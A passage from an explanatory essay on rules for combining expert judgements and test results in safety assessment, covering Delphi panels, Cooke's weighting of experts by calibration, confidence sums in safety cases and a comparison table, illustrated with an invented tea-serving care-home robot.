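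A Delphi panel doesn't have to agree. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have fundamental reasons for disagreeing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts write down an estimate and their reasons, discuss them as a group, and then give a second estimate that need not match anyone else's. For the tea robot, this would combine the independent scores with a proper conversation between the nurse and the engineers.

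Pooling the beliefs of a large panel does not turn them into measurements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The researchers describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

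### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. The analyst first asks all the experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For the tea robot, these might be about burns in other care homes. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that the true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it should have a 5% chance of exceeding.

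Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains, the calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. Two invented experts might score as follows:

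| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Half the true answers fell outside B's ranges, so B was badly overconfident. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and often drops anyone who scores below a cut-off. If A and B are equally informative, A gets more than 4,000 times B's weight.

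Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to check experts in this way. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the weights on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. The weighted estimates beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

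This is stronger evidence than most rules for combining opinions have, but it relies on the method's own score, which is calibration multiplied by informativeness. The weighted estimates scored higher because their ranges were narrower, although their calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). A safety assessor may care more about whether the range contains the truth than about how narrow it is.

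Critics doubt that a short quiz can identify the best experts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The quiz is even less reliable when its questions are related. For example, if they all concern burns in the same unusually bad year, every expert will err in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18–21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11–13 independent ones.

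The method can also leave most of a panel with almost no influence. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated how likely frail patients were to die within 30 days, and two of them, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the estimates ranged from 11.9% to 50.8% with these weights and from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights. The two residents may well have been right. Similarly, the tea robot's third assessor could dominate the verdict or have no effect on it, depending on how they answered 20 questions about something else.

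Equal weights may be good enough when everyone on the panel is competent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports an experiment that used Cooke's weighting to combine the answers of several AI models. Simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong, and the weighting helped most after unreliable models were added.

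However the experts are weighted, the analyst should combine their whole distributions instead of averaging the ends of their ranges. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining the distributions gives a distribution that covers both ranges, so a reader can still see that the experts disagreed.

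### Putting a number on a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, and some engineers want to calculate how much confidence to place in the whole argument. Rushby (2017) explains why this is tempting. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for one of the less critical levels. Without a measure of confidence, nobody can say how much less assurance the shorter list provides.

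One cautious method is to add up the doubts. Suppose the tea robot's team is 90% sure it has found the significant hazards, 98% sure the robot releases a cup only when someone is holding it, and 99% sure a carer can stop the arm. The doubts are 10%, 2% and 1%. If the robot is safe whenever all three claims are true, the doubt about the whole argument is at most 13%, whether or not the doubts are independent. Multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer here, but it assumes independence.

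Adding up the doubts about each claim becomes useless for long arguments. With 20 claims held at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so a team could lose all its confidence by setting out its reasoning in more detail. Multiplying the confidence levels would give 36%, but this requires the claims to be independent, and there is seldom good evidence that they are.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, made a more basic criticism in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12 proposals and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. They also found cases in which the calculations gave implausible results. Validating the proposals would take controlled experiments or a comparison with the history of real systems, but proponents usually offered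 only an example in which the calculation produced a plausible number.

Some defenders have replied with simpler methods, based on elementary probability, that avoid those counterexamples. These methods answer the mathematical objection but not the demand for evidence. Another reply is to rely less on the numbers. Slides from NCC Group (2024), a security company, recommend using a conservative sum of doubts to explore trade-offs, and leave the verdict to an evaluator's written judgement.

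That more modest use is easier to defend. In the tea robot's case, the calculation shows that most of the doubt is about undiscovered hazards, so another 500 force trials would be a poor use of the team's time. But the 10% figure for that doubt is a guess, because no trial can count hazards that nobody has thought of. If the team raises it to 30% because of the third assessor's score of 3, confidence in the whole argument drops from 87% to 67%, and the team has no data for choosing between the two estimates.

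### How the rules compare

A team can assess any rule for combining judgements and measurements by asking whether good results elsewhere can hide a severe hazard, whether an outsider can check the verdict, and whether the rule preserves dissenting opinions.

| Rule | Can a severe hazard be averaged away? | Can an outsider check the verdict? | What happens to the rating of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Yes | Yes, if the team fixed the weights in advance | It disappears into the average |
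| Gate | Not if the hazard has its own condition | Yes | It fails the robot if every rating must pass |
| Veto | Not if an assessor notices it | Only if the assessor gives reasons | It decides the verdict |
| Mandatory inquiry | Not while the inquiry is open | Yes, if the team records why it closed the inquiry | Somebody investigates it |
| Bayesian updating | Yes, if one failure rate covers both mild and severe harm | Yes | It has to become a prior, which clean trials can outweigh |
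| Conservative Bayesian inference | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, but the prior confidence needs its own evidence | It may lower the prior confidence that the team can defend |
| Delphi | Yes, in the final average | Partly, because the experts are anonymous | The reasons survive if the facilitator keeps them |
| Cooke's method | Yes, if the expert who saw it has little weight | Yes, if the analyst publishes the seed questions | It may get almost all the weight or none |
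| Sum of doubts in a safety case | No, because one large doubt limits the total | Partly, because many of the inputs are guesses | It increases the doubt about a claim |

A team should fix its definitions, weights and pass marks before it sees the results. A panel that decides afterwards how much agreement counts as consensus can set the threshold low enough to find consensus on almost any question. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a review of earlier reviews, found no uniform definition of consensus, and many studies left theirs unclear or unreported.

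These rules do different jobs, so a team can use several of them. A Delphi panel or Cooke's method can supply the prior confidence, conservative Bayesian inference can combine it with the trial results, and a gate can compare the outcome with a limit for each kind of harm. None of these steps addresses a hazard that one assessor noticed but nobody measured, so the team also needs an inquiry that the other results can't override.

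With these rules, the invented robot doesn't pass yet. Even if the team can defend its 90% prior confidence, 500 clean handovers give only 93% confidence that hard contacts are rarer than one in 1,000, but the care home wanted 95%. The robot needs another 330 handovers without a hard contact. The team must also find out why one assessor gave it a 3, perhaps by running extra handovers with the volunteer leaning forward, so that the elbow passes close to the face. These extra handovers can't count towards the 330, because the team would choose them to provoke a problem, so they wouldn't represent ordinary use.
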